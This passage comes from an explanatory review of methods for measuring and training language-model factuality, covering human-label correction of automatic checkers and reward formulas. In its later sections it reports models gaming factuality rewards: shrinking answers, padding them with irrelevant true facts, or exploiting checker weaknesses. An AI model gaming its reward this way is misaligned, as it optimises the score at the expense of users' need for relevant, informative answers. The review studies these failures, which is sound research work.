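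With this many disagreements, the basic formula saves almost no work. If people accepted 164 of the 200 claims, their labels alone would give 82%, with a margin of error of 5.3 points, and the corrected estimate has a margin of 5.2 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a better version, which multiplies the checker's labels by a weight, λ:

corrected share = λ × checker's average + average of (human label − λ × checker's label)

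The best weight in the example is about 0.52, which gives an estimate of 81.5% with a margin of 4.2 points. Without the checker, people would have to label about 320 claims to be that precise. That number is the *effective sample size*, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses to compare such methods. At three minutes per claim, the checker saves 6 of the 16 hours it would take to label 320 claims. If people had disagreed with the checker on only 10 claims (accepting 7 that it rejected and rejecting 3 that it accepted), their 200 labels would have given an effective sample size of about 650. We calculated all the figures in this example.

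A worse checker therefore saves less time, but doesn't bias the estimate. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* also describes ways to use human labels more efficiently, such as sampling more often from claims the checker is unsure about. None of these methods corrects individual labels, so they can't show which claims in an answer are false.

The estimate becomes biased if the human labels are wrong, because the formula treats them as correct. Suppose 82% of the claims are supported, and annotators accept all of those plus 40% of the unsupported ones. They would mark 89% of the claims as supported, and the basic formula would give about 88%. Collecting more labels would narrow the margin of error but not remove the bias.

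One remedy for annotators' mistakes is to have an expert review some of their labels. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026), a machine labels everything, annotators label a random sample, and an expert reviews a random part of that sample. The expert's labels are used to correct the annotators', which are used to correct the machine's. The expert has to review some items on which the annotators agreed, since they may all have made the same mistake. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia discussion pages, this method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, provided the annotators' labels were informative.

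The method still depends on the expert being right, which is doubtful for research reports because the PhD students missed so many planted errors. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* points out the more basic difficulty that a text may not contain the information needed to assign the true label. A similar problem arises when annotators can't find enough evidence for a claim.

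*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a method that compares several imperfect labels instead of relying on trusted ones. The method requires the labellers' mistakes to be independent after accounting for measured features of the items. If a piece of evidence is so hard to find that most labellers miss it, their mistakes are not independent, and the method can fail.

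### Training on automatic factuality scores

Training a model takes so many labels that paying people to check every claim is seldom affordable. An early alternative was to use an automatic checker's labels directly. In *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024), GPT-3.5 split a model's answers into atomic facts and checked each one against Wikipedia. The training then favoured sentences in which every fact was supported and answers with a high overall score. For each round, the latest version of the model answered 1,140 new prompts and the checker labelled its answers. At the $4 per answer that Min and colleagues paid, human labels would have cost at least $4,560 per round (our calculation).

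Because factual precision doesn't penalize omissions, Huang and Chen used a score called F1@K, which assumes that the reader wants at least K facts:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where recall = min(1, number of claims / K)

With K set to 100, a correct answer with one claim scores only 0.02. An answer had to score above 0.75 to count as good, so even a flawless one needed more than 60 claims. That encourages padding when a question calls for only ten facts. As published, the formula also counts unsupported claims towards recall. An answer with 100 claims, 40 of them unsupported, would get the same score as a flawless answer with 60 (our calculation).

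In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) used a checker, VeriScore, to score answers while the model was learning, instead of labelling a batch beforehand. They first had to cut VeriScore's time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds. When they rewarded factual accuracy alone, the model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers.

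Rewarding detail as well wouldn't have been enough, because a model can add true facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then offered information about immigration law instead and listed many correct facts about it.

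The final reward had three parts:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

Here F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. λ sets how much detail counts, and μ sets how much quality counts. Because of the logarithm, each extra supported claim adds less as the answer grows. Going from 5 to 10 supported claims adds 0.61 to the logarithm, while going from 50 to 55 adds only 0.09 (our calculation). The last term is meant to discourage irrelevant answers.

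Across six test sets, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, while the number of supported claims rose by 23%. An AI judge found no loss of helpfulness. However, the original, slower form of VeriScore also measured the final results, so the test might not have revealed whether the model had learned to exploit a weakness in VeriScore's rules.

Other training methods have similar safeguards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a reward based on a checklist of facts prepared in advance with a length penalty and a separate reward for general quality. The method in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) scores each sentence of a model's reasoning against evidence and also rewards a correct final answer. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with two rewards based on automatic checking, one of which includes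 terms for detail and relevance.

These safeguards don't correct the checker's mistakes. VeriScore and SAFE often reject true claims because they fail to find the evidence, so a model trained on their labels may learn to leave out obscure but true facts. Its automatic score would rise even though its answers had become less informative. Training can also change how often the checker is wrong, because the trained model writes different kinds of claims. A correction based on human labels collected before training may no longer be valid, and people would have to label a new random sample of its claims.
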